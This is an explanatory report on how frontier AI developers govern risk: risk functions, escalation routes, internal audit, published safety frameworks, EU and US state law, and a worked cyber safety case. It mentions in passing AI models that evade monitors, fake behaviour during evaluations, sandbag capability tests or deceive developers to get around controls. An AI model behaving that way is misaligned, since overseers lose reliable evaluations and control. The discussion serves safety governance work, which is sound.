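# Risk Functions, Escalation Routes and Safety Cases at Frontier AI Developers: Practice and Evidence

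## The three instruments and how to tell whether they work

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models could help attackers break into computer networks or build biological weapons, and could act against the wishes of the people who run them. Developers therefore have to decide how much danger to accept with each new model and who can order a halt. This work is called risk management, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) defines as the activities that eliminate a risk or reduce its likelihood and severity to an acceptable level. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had staff and procedures for it. The practices are newer at frontier developers, and Ziosi and colleagues find that they often fit poorly with established frameworks.

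Frontier AI developers manage much of their risk through three internal instruments. A risk function is a group, separate from the people who build or sell products, whose job is to assess risk and challenge those people. An escalation route is the set path for passing a warning from whoever notices a problem to someone with authority to act. A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

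The three instruments depend on one another, as a hypothetical example shows. A developer lets a new model write and run code on the company's own servers before release. The safety case rests on the claim that the model can do little damage, because an automated monitor reviews every action and a person looks at whatever the monitor flags. An engineer then discovers that one kind of job has bypassed the monitor for two weeks. This discovery is a defeater, a reason that, if true, breaks a step of the argument. If nobody had written the safety case, the engineer might well have taken the gap for a routine bug, because there would have been no written record that anything depended on the monitor. If the company had no escalation route, the engineer would have told a team lead who had a deadline to meet. Without a risk function of some standing, the news would have gone no further than the executive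 who wanted the model in use, and nobody would have been there to object when that executive weighed the gap against the schedule.

### Who does what: the three lines model

Most listed companies divide these duties using the three lines model. The people who do the work are responsible for its risks, a risk function supports and challenges them, and internal audit checks both. The model's origins are unclear, but Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, finds a similar idea in a 1999 paper by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. According to Schuett, the model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

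Schuett's article maps the model onto jobs at an AI company. The first line includes the research lead, who runs a project and owns its risks, and the chief scientific or technology officer above them. The chief risk officer heads the second line, which includes a risk team and usually the lawyers, though lawyers who can make decisions rather than only advise count as first line. The chief audit executive heads the third line. Schuett would rather keep technical safety and policy teams out of the second line, despite their apparent fit, because they rarely regard risk management as their responsibility.

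The chief risk officer is an executive who tells the board how large the risks are and what the company is doing about them. A board risk committee, made up of directors, receives those reports and oversees how much risk the company takes, and the full board can replace the chief executive. Internal auditors are employees who answer to the board, usually through its audit committee, rather than to management. Their head tells the directors how far they can trust the chief risk officer's reports. In the example of the unmonitored jobs, the chief risk officer would report the gap and the repair, the risk committee would ask whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and the auditors would check the logs to see whether the monitor now covers every job.

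Because the second line is part of management, management can also reorganise it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### The argument for internal audit, and its limits

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes the fullest argument that frontier developers need the third line. It starts from the problem that outside directors work part-time and know mostly what executives tell them, which may be what the executives think they want to hear. As of 2024, Schuett saw no sign in public information that frontier developers had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function. This is probably out of date, because internal audit is standard at listed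 companies and Anthropic became one in November 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). But auditors who check the accounts do not necessarily check the safety of models. Schuett's earlier article found that the big technology companies already had internal audit teams, but that these often neglected the harm AI could do to society.

Schuett would have such auditors check the company's own model evaluations. A developer may never have tested for some dangerous capability, or may have tested for it in a laboratory setting that predicts little about real use. The people who built the model often evaluate it during training, and they have a strong incentive to play down a worrying result. Most evaluations also look only at behaviour, which a deceptive model could fake. Auditors could also check whether the company keeps to its frontier safety framework, the published policy on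 which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Pausing a model under such a policy is expensive, so the staff involved have reason to conclude that the safeguards suffice. By sitting in on meetings, interviewing people and reading documents, auditors could find out whether the company follows the policy in substance or only on paper. Schuett also proposes a less usual duty, which is to serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Because the auditors are independent of management but inside the company, employees could bring them secret material without leaking it.

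Schuett concedes three limits. First, auditing can slow development. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. Second, senior managers can capture the auditors through informal influence, even if the auditors are formally independent. Third, the benefits depend on able people, and few people know both auditing and AI.

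Schuett thinks the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. Friction looks like the weakest objection, since auditors are there to find faulty tests, even when that causes delay. Capture is more serious because a board that trusts a captured auditor may be worse off than one that knows it has no auditor. Critics of the three lines model have long complained that it gives a false sense of security. Schuett proposes adding outside auditors, which researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also favour because of the weaknesses of voluntary self-governance.

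Schuett left open how to set up such a function. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) reduce the problem to four choices: what the auditors examine, who employs them, how often they conduct audits and what they are allowed to see.

An audit can cover the model, the systems around it, or the developer's governance. Auditing the model, for instance by checking whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what it can really do, gives the most direct view of the danger, but the findings become outdated fastest. Findings about the surrounding systems, such as access controls, logging and incident response, stay valid longer but don't measure how dangerous the model is. Governance audits examine who decides on a release and whether warnings reach them. These audits are cheap and their findings last, but they can miss technical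 problems. Before its 2017 breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched for attackers to exploit.

Employees can audit secret material within the company's security controls, but they seem less independent because they are reviewing their own employer. An outside audit firm looks more independent and can start faster, but the company has to share sensitive information outside its own walls. Gomez and colleagues lean towards an internal chief audit executive who brings in specialists. A company can also change its approach over time. Monzo, a British online bank, went from fully outsourced audit in 2018 to a largely in-house team by 2024.

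The professional norm for high-risk areas is one audit a year, but major AI models are released roughly every 110 days, so about three releases pass between audits. Gomez and colleagues propose keeping the annual cycle for governance, examining whatever changes fastest more often, and adding rapid six-to-eight-week reviews after incidents.

What the auditors can conclude depends on what they can access. Policies and procedures let them judge only whether a control is well designed. To learn whether it works, they need interviews, incident records and, for technical controls, logs and test results. But the most sensitive items, above all the model's weights (its trained parameters), could do catastrophic harm if stolen. Developers can grant partial access, as OpenAI did when it gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, time-limited and rate-limited access to the internal reasoning of two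 of its models. Where even partial access cannot be given, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to state openly that they can offer only limited assurance.

### The parts of an escalation route

An audit takes weeks, and the engineer who found the unmonitored jobs needs something faster. A complete escalation route has five parts. The first is a trigger that defines what staff must report; "any job that runs outside the monitor" is clearer than "serious concerns". The second is a recipient, who holds a named post and has a deputy for nights and holidays. The third is a deadline for the recipient to answer, say 24 hours, after which an unanswered warning goes up a level. The fourth is stop authority, which lets someone on the route halt a training run, test, release or service without first getting agreement from those who want it to continue. The fifth is a bypass for when the recipient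 is the problem. Schuett imagines an engineer who believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. That engineer needs a way to report the concern without going through the research lead.

It can be hard to tell from outside a company who holds stop authority. Stokel-Walker found that Anthropic's share-offering prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, read the filing as showing who can pause a release, and asked whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. At OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards and the chief executive or a delegate decides, so the advisory group has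 no stop authority. A committee of the non-profit that controls the company does have it, and can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

Some arithmetic shows why a route with no obviously broken part can still fail most of the time. The numbers are invented. Suppose that somebody notices a danger sign with probability 0.9, that a person who notices it recognises what it means with probability 0.7, passes it up with probability 0.6, and that whoever receives it acts with probability 0.8. The warning succeeds only if all four things happen:

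0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.30

So the route fails about 70% of the time, even though every step works more often than not. If there is a second, fully independent route with the same odds, both fail with probability 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.49, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 51%.

A second channel is fully independent of the first when different people notice and interpret the problem and a different person decides what to do. Most second channels, such as a hotline or a mailbox for concerns, duplicate only some of these steps, so the gain is smaller.

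| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Chance that the warning leads to action |
|---|---|
| One route | 30% |
| Two routes that share nothing | 51% |
| Two routes that share the people who notice and recognise the danger | 46% |
| Two routes that also share the decision-maker | 42% |

In the last arrangement, even an unlimited number of extra channels could not raise the figure much above 50%, because every warning still has to go through the same people at the start and the same office at the end. One separate route does slightly better than any number of channels into the same office.

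In practice, escalation routes often depend on the same information and people, and face the same pressures. The risk function commonly works from test results and logs that the builders produce. Schuett's 2022 article cites a warning from research on the three lines model that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show. Auditors in other industries sometimes side with the managers they are supposed to monitor. Many directors of OpenAI's non-profit also sit on the board of the company it controls, though the chair of the safety committee does not. Fear is perhaps the hardest shared problem to remove. An employee who expects punishment for speaking up will probably avoid the hotline as well as their manager. A launch date also puts pressure on everyone who might receive the concern at the same time.

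### Four grades of evidence

Whether any of this reduces harm is a separate question, and the evidence on it comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest.

| Grade | Typical evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure exists on paper | A published policy, an organisation chart | Whether anyone uses it |
| Staff followed it | Audit findings, dated records, interviews | Whether it made any difference |
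| It changed a decision | A delayed release, a withdrawn model, an added safeguard | Whether the new decision was better |
| Harm fell | Accident, loss or injury rates, against a fair comparison | Whether something else caused the fall |

Outsiders mostly see the lowest grade of evidence, which is written policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that scores published policies, gave Microsoft half marks for internal audit because its framework mentions independent internal audit but doesn't make clear whether auditors test that controls work or only that staff followed the procedure. Equifax failed to put its written policy into practice. Gomez and colleagues also point to Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of actual operations found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

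A changed decision is better evidence that an instrument works, because it shows that the instrument can override what somebody wanted. The absence of changed decisions is hard to interpret, because a company that has never halted a release may have a powerless risk function, or one so respected that nobody brings it a dangerous proposal.

Only the top grade is outcome evidence, meaning data on whether accidents or losses fell, and the three lines model has almost none. Schuett's 2022 article found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The nearest results concern internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, but this is evidence only about perceptions. Other studies link internal audit to better prevention and detection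 of fraud, a frequent and countable harm that is very different from a catastrophe. Schuett suggests three reasons for the lack of evidence: nobody can run randomised trials on company structure, each company implements the model differently, and scholars have an incentive to study financial performance because practitioners care most about it. Studies of risk officers in banks provide more outcome evidence because banks fail often enough for researchers to count the failures.

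Catastrophes are rare, and that alone would make most attempts to measure the instruments' effect fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each company faces a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe every year, and that good instruments halve it to 1 in 200. The chance of seeing no catastrophe at ten companies over five years is then about 61% without the instruments and about 78% with them. Because a clean record is the most likely result either way, it is weak evidence that the instruments work. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 100 would take about 300 company-years without a catastrophe, or thirty years at ten companies, and the models would change many times in that period.

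Less serious incidents are more common, but counts of them are hard to interpret. A company that repairs its escalation route will at first record more warnings and near misses because staff have started to report them. A rising count can therefore mean that danger is growing or that the route has begun to work.

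## What published safety frameworks contain and what the law requires

Frontier safety frameworks are the main public source on who decides about risk inside an AI developer. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. The twelve cover much the same topics. All include something on accountability, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. They differ far more in whether they name a person or committee who could order the halt.

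### Who decides at each developer

For Google DeepMind, the comparison below draws on version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and a Google governance report (2026). For the other six companies, it draws on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, whose researchers finished their work before February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks, so the comparison may be out of date for those two.

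| Developer | Named risk officer | Who decides | Board oversight | Internal audit | Incident procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | None | Framework names nobody; a launch forum approves releases | Some directors sit on an AGI council | None mentioned | Mentioned, not described |
| Meta | None | A leadership team | Little or nothing | None | Little or nothing |
| Amazon | None | Senior executives receive any result above a threshold | Little or nothing | None | Partial |
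| xAI | None | Vague | Little or nothing | Own reviews, no independent audit | Detailed, but each step is discretionary |
| NVIDIA | None | Risk teams that can intervene, roles undefined | Little or nothing | None | Detailed, with regular drills |
| G42 | Partial | A board of four senior staff | Little or nothing | Checks compliance only | Partial |
| Naver | None | The board or its risk committee | Board takes the final decision | None | Little or nothing |

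The frameworks from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, are the clearest about who makes decisions. Neither company trains models as capable as Google DeepMind's, so the clearest procedures do not cover the models that pose most of the danger.

Google DeepMind added a three-sentence governance section to its framework in version 3.1. In it, Google says that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", with escalation procedures, but names no post, committee or deadline. A GovAI researcher complains in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) that readers cannot learn who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Of the five parts of a complete escalation route, the framework supplies only the trigger, which is a set of test results that prompt a closer assessment.

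Google's governance report partly explains who decides on model releases. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves them, and an AGI Futures Council brings together senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Its reviewers want Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit.

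The framework requires Google DeepMind to write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, when a model reaches a "critical capability level". These levels are abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. For misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, the remaining risk has to be acceptable only before an external release. For models that can greatly speed up AI research, the requirement also covers "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating that research or building the company's security systems. The model in the earlier example, which writes and runs code on its developer's own servers, would need a safety case for internal use at Google DeepMind only if it had reached the research threshold and the company classed the use as high-risk.

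Version 3.1 also adds a lower threshold, for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that they might undermine human control. Google DeepMind will periodically assess the risk from such models, including from their high-risk internal use, and add safeguards if the risk is too high. This extends the framework, but the GovAI researcher finds the threshold vague and cannot tell which tests would show that a model had crossed it.

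When deciding whether to accept misuse risk, Google DeepMind may take into account what other companies' public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and poorly protected, the framework treats the added risk from Google's own release as probably low. This condition deserves more suspicion than the others. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns of this kind of collective decline in standards.

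### How the frameworks score

That study, most of whose researchers were from the non-profit SaferAI, compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it never mentioned the subject, 25% for sparse information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and up to 100% for exemplary detail. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a commitment such as "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups, a second scored governance, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

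The scores are low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. G42 came third with 24%, but its result needs some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. Much of the shortfall is therefore not due to technical limits.

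This is most obvious in risk governance, where the median was 20% and the copying company would reach 75%, the widest gap in the study. Companies can appoint a risk officer without any new science.

| Element of risk governance | Best score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure for deciding whether to proceed | 75% (six companies) | Ten of the twelve score at least 50% |
| Board committee overseeing risk | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) | Nine score 10% or less |
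| Management risk committee | 90% (G42) | Nine score 0% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | Eight score 0% |
| Central risk function | 50% (NVIDIA) | Nine score 0% |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven score 0% |

Most companies had a procedure for deciding whether to proceed, but few had anyone whose job was to challenge the decision-makers. Even Anthropic's high mark for a risk officer is ambiguous, because its Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and deployment decisions and was therefore poorly placed to challenge them. Where audits existed, they also provided little challenge. G42's internal auditors check compliance with the framework, and Anthropic limited its outside reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

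The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, used almost the same governance criteria in July 2025. It gave Anthropic 48%, OpenAI 38%, xAI 23%, Google DeepMind 16% and Meta 15%. None of the five had a central risk function, and only Anthropic scored above zero for internal audit. Google DeepMind got 90% for having a committee that advises management on risk. Its current governance section mentions no such committee, so readers can now learn less about this than before.

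For the latest edition (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic again did best overall, with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. On safety frameworks, the category that includes risk governance, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The "governance and accountability" category is less useful here because three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing. The reviewers found the newer frameworks more complete but still lacking measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. They found no procedure at xAI that linked a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment, and they objected that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

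Both exercises mainly score documents, which are the lowest grade of evidence. The SaferAI researchers concede that a careful company with a short framework will score badly, and that a company that ignores its good framework will score well. xAI had promised to share its test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. A framework can also earn full marks for a threshold set far too high to catch anything. The Future of Life Institute also considers research, incidents and a company survey, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of the nine companies did not answer the survey. Scores depend heavily on which material is assessed. SaferAI's researchers gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

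### The European Code of Practice

Legislators have started to build on these documents. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaching them. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

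That chapter requires two things that bear directly on safety cases and risk functions. The first is a safety and security model report, which a company must send to the EU's AI Office before it puts a new model on the market. In the report, the company must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, state the safety margin, list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to go ahead. This comes close to a legal requirement for a safety case, and the conditions the company must list are known in safety cases as defeaters.

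The other is a commitment to allocate responsibility for systemic risk. Companies must make the board responsible for oversight and divide the remaining duties much as the three lines model does. The executive in the second line, such as a chief risk officer, must not also run research or product development. This rule is stricter than anything SaferAI's researchers found in the public frameworks, where eight of the twelve companies mentioned no risk officer at all. Companies must also give everyone with such a duty enough staff, money and information. If the signatories keep these commitments, they should already be introducing some of the measures that the comparison above shows as missing from the public frameworks. Outsiders will have trouble checking, though, because the model reports go to the AI Office and the public gets summaries at most.

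The Code also sets some standards for content, and according to METR it requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. By contrast, every company in SaferAI's study scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. A document can also meet the formal requirements without promising much safety. METR (2025) published a template framework, based mainly on the Code, that any developer may copy. METR warned that it did not believe the text "reduces risks to acceptable levels" and would not recommend it if the regulations did not exist.

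### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California took a lighter approach. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it was the first American state law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

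Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the process, and how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The law leaves the content to the company, so a developer could lawfully set high thresholds or adopt weak governance, provided it followed the framework it published.

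The public cannot see internal use, so the law adds a second duty. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The duty covers only assessments the developer has made, so a company that does little assessment will have little to report.

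Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers injuries or deaths resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The two-week monitoring gap in the earlier example would probably not count, because the jobs went unmonitored by accident and nobody was hurt, but a regulator would still want to learn from such a near miss.

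The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a violation of the company's own framework. That maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. SaferAI's researchers add that what would count as violating a framework remains legally unclear, which is a serious problem because so many of the promises contain words like "as appropriate".

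ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance, so the attorney general must rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and suspicion. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, are more hopeful. They describe the law as a way to collect evidence so that legislators can write better rules later, and they think officials can still achieve a lot with it through early choices, such as how much detail to expect in a framework. But they agree that California needs a stronger system for evaluating companies' claims.

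New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian model. Under the terms that Governor Kathy Hochul announced on signing it in December 2025, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the companies. The announced start date is 1 January 2027. Illinois has since passed a similar law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed and that those that passed match what the industry already did.

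### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that SaferAI's researchers scored, since 2023. In December 2025 it responded to SB 53 by adding a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic said it would use the new document to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the older policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and set out what the company thinks best practice should be. OpenAI similarly separated the two in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses the legal duties and includes a section on who is responsible for managing risk, while its older Preparedness Framework contains the practices that go further.

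Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, attacked this arrangement in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his charge that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker alternative to its main policy, and that the new document has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". SB 53 requires a company to describe how it handles internal risk, but the description need not include any binding commitments. If Calvin is right, Anthropic has used that freedom for internal deployments, where outsiders have the least information.

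Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied at length. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended both the compliance framework and recent changes to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. He also pointed out that Anthropic had helped to get SB 53 passed when AI regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version.

The appeal to flexibility has some merit. The scaling policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, its fifth version that year, and a company that could be sued over any line would revise it less freely or put less in it. But the reply doesn't address Calvin's narrower point that the legally binding document could have contained at least one firm rule about internal use. SaferAI's study gives Calvin some indirect support. Its researchers could have scored either of Anthropic's documents and chose the scaling policy because it was "more comprehensive",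 so the best score in the study belongs to a policy that Anthropic regards as voluntary.

### Does a duty to keep promises lead to weaker promises?

If a law punishes companies for breaking their own promises but lets them choose what to promise, the legally safest framework is one that promises little. A company's lawyers would plausibly have reason to replace "will" with "may".

Several facts fit this prediction. Two leading developers put their legal commitments into separate documents within five months of SB 53 taking effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if danger came close. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how Anthropic in February 2026 abandoned its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

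However, the law is a poor explanation for the lost pledges. Anthropic dropped its pledge from its voluntary policy, which it had already separated from its legal obligations, so a wish to avoid fines of $1 million does not explain the change very well. Competition explains it better, and some of the companies did make their new pledges depend on what rivals do. Frameworks had also begun to weaken before Newsom signed SB 53. xAI removed specific capability thresholds between its draft and the final version of August 2025, a month before the signing, though it may have acted in anticipation of regulation, since the European Code was already public.

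Some documents became stronger as the legal deadlines approached. Google DeepMind kept a single framework, and version 3.1 added the lower thresholds and tighter security against insider theft. The GovAI researcher welcomed the decision not to write a separate compliance document. GovAI colleagues had called such documents unnecessary at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's example shows that a company can use one document under both legal systems, although the three vague sentences on governance may be one drawback of this approach.

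There is little evidence that the law has made frameworks weaker, but fairly good evidence that it has led companies to separate what they promise from what they can be punished for. This separation matters most in California, where the law lets each company decide what its framework contains. It matters less under the European Code, which prescribes roles and the contents of the model report, so signatories cannot escape these requirements by promising less. Scoring both the compliance frameworks and the voluntary policies on SaferAI's 65 criteria would show how much protection companies leave out when a promise becomes enforceable.

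## A safety case worked through: the argument that a model cannot do the harm

Frameworks set out when a developer must assess a model. The conclusion that the model is safe enough rests on an argument, and developers often leave much of it unwritten. For most models so far, the argument has been that the model could not do serious harm even if someone tried to misuse it and no safeguard stopped them. This is called an inability argument. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote one about cyberattacks for developers to fill in. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. They chose inability because it is the simplest argument, and cyberattacks because researchers already understand that threat fairly well.

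### Claims, arguments and evidence

The template uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "this model cannot help a novice break into a power grid". Evidence is a test result, a document or an expert's judgement. An argument connects a claim to whatever supports it. The template mainly uses two kinds of argument. Decomposition breaks a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to check. For example, a developer cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so it tests the model on exercises.

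Each step also needs an assumption, which the notation records as a side-claim. For example, a developer that splits a claim into parts assumes that the parts cover everything that matters, and one that uses exercises in place of real attacks assumes that the exercises resemble those attacks. Much of the weakness in a safety case lies in these assumptions, because they are easy to make without noticing.

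Suppose a developer wants to release a model through an online service. The top claim in its safety case is that "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Goemans and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet measure such risks reliably enough to compare them with a threshold. They split the claim into conventional attacks, which resemble past ones, and novel attacks that AI might make possible.

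No developer can test a model on attacks that nobody has imagined. For these, the template relies on the developer's promises to watch for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline if necessary. This half of the case therefore depends on the company's response rather than the model's inability. It fails if an attack does its damage before anyone notices, or if the company hesitates to withdraw a product that earns it money. A developer that has published the model's weights cannot withdraw it, because other people have copies.

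### From threats to test results

For conventional attacks, the developer writes a list of risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. The template's main example is a technical non-expert who looks for vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The developer claims that its model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up. It starts with the risk models that require the least ability, assuming that a model that cannot help with easy attacks will not help with hard ones. This assumption fails if the list omits an easy route. The developer cannot test for threats it has not thought of, and it may not know about some attack methods because governments keep them secret. It can ask a national cybersecurity agency for advice.

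The developer then chooses proxy tasks, which stand in for the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver finds a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The developer also needs to know how well people do on these challenges. In an invented example, non-experts with a search engine solve 6 of 40 and apprentices solve 18. If non-experts who also use the model solve 9, the model has helped them but has not made them as good as apprentices, so the developer records the claim as supported.

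Commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly. Scoring skills separately can also miss what a model achieves by combining them. A developer can check for both problems by letting outsiders choose the tasks and adding exercises that simulate a whole attack. It is harder to make volunteers in an experiment as determined as real criminals.

The choice of tasks can decide the outcome of an evaluation. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cyber challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. That put it above Google's alert threshold, the point at which a model may be approaching a critical capability level. But Google and an outside partner had also built 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks, and the model solved none from start to finish. Google concluded that the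 model had not reached the critical level, a conclusion that would have been much harder to defend on the older tests alone.

### From "failed our tests" to "cannot do it"

A model that fails a task may still be able to do it on another attempt, or with different tools or instructions. Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each cyber challenge and counted one success as enough to show that the model could solve it. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on average once in 100 tries will fail 10 in a row about 90% of the time, and 200 in a row about 13% of the time. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts with that model will almost certainly succeed at least once.

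More attempts reduce that problem, but testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. They can improve the instructions, give the model tools, add software that helps it work through many steps, and fine-tune it (train it further on relevant examples). For the most serious risk models, Goemans and colleagues want testers to continue until no known technique is likely to bring a large improvement. A developer can detect weak elicitation by trying harder, but it cannot test techniques that people will invent after the release, or fine-tune on an attacker's secret data. The template allows for this with a margin of safety. In the invented example, the developer could set its limit at 12 challenges instead of 18.

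A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. They proposed fine-tuning as a check, because training on correct solutions should bring out an ability that the model is hiding. A jump in scores can reveal sandbagging, but the lack of one cannot rule it out, because the training examples may have been poor. Sandbagging also looks less remote now. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Gemini models correctly recognising simulated scenarios as tests, and a model that can do this is closer to being able to sandbag.

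In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each of the template's defeaters holds. They used a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert estimates, with language models in place of the experts.

| Defeater | Can a developer test for it before release? | Estimate by Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
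| Harm from new kinds of attack outpaces monitoring | Only by rehearsing its response | 71% |
| The developer is reluctant to shut the model down | No | 67% |
| Serious attack methods stay secret | No, though governments can advise | 69% |
| Evaluators choose tasks that favour a safe result | Yes, with independent choice of tasks | 66% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | Partly, with realistic whole attacks | 68% |
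| Others enhance the model in ways testers cannot see | Only for techniques already known | 62% |
| Attackers have better data for fine-tuning | No | 73% |
| The model schemes and resists fine-tuning | Partly, but a clean result proves little | 19% |

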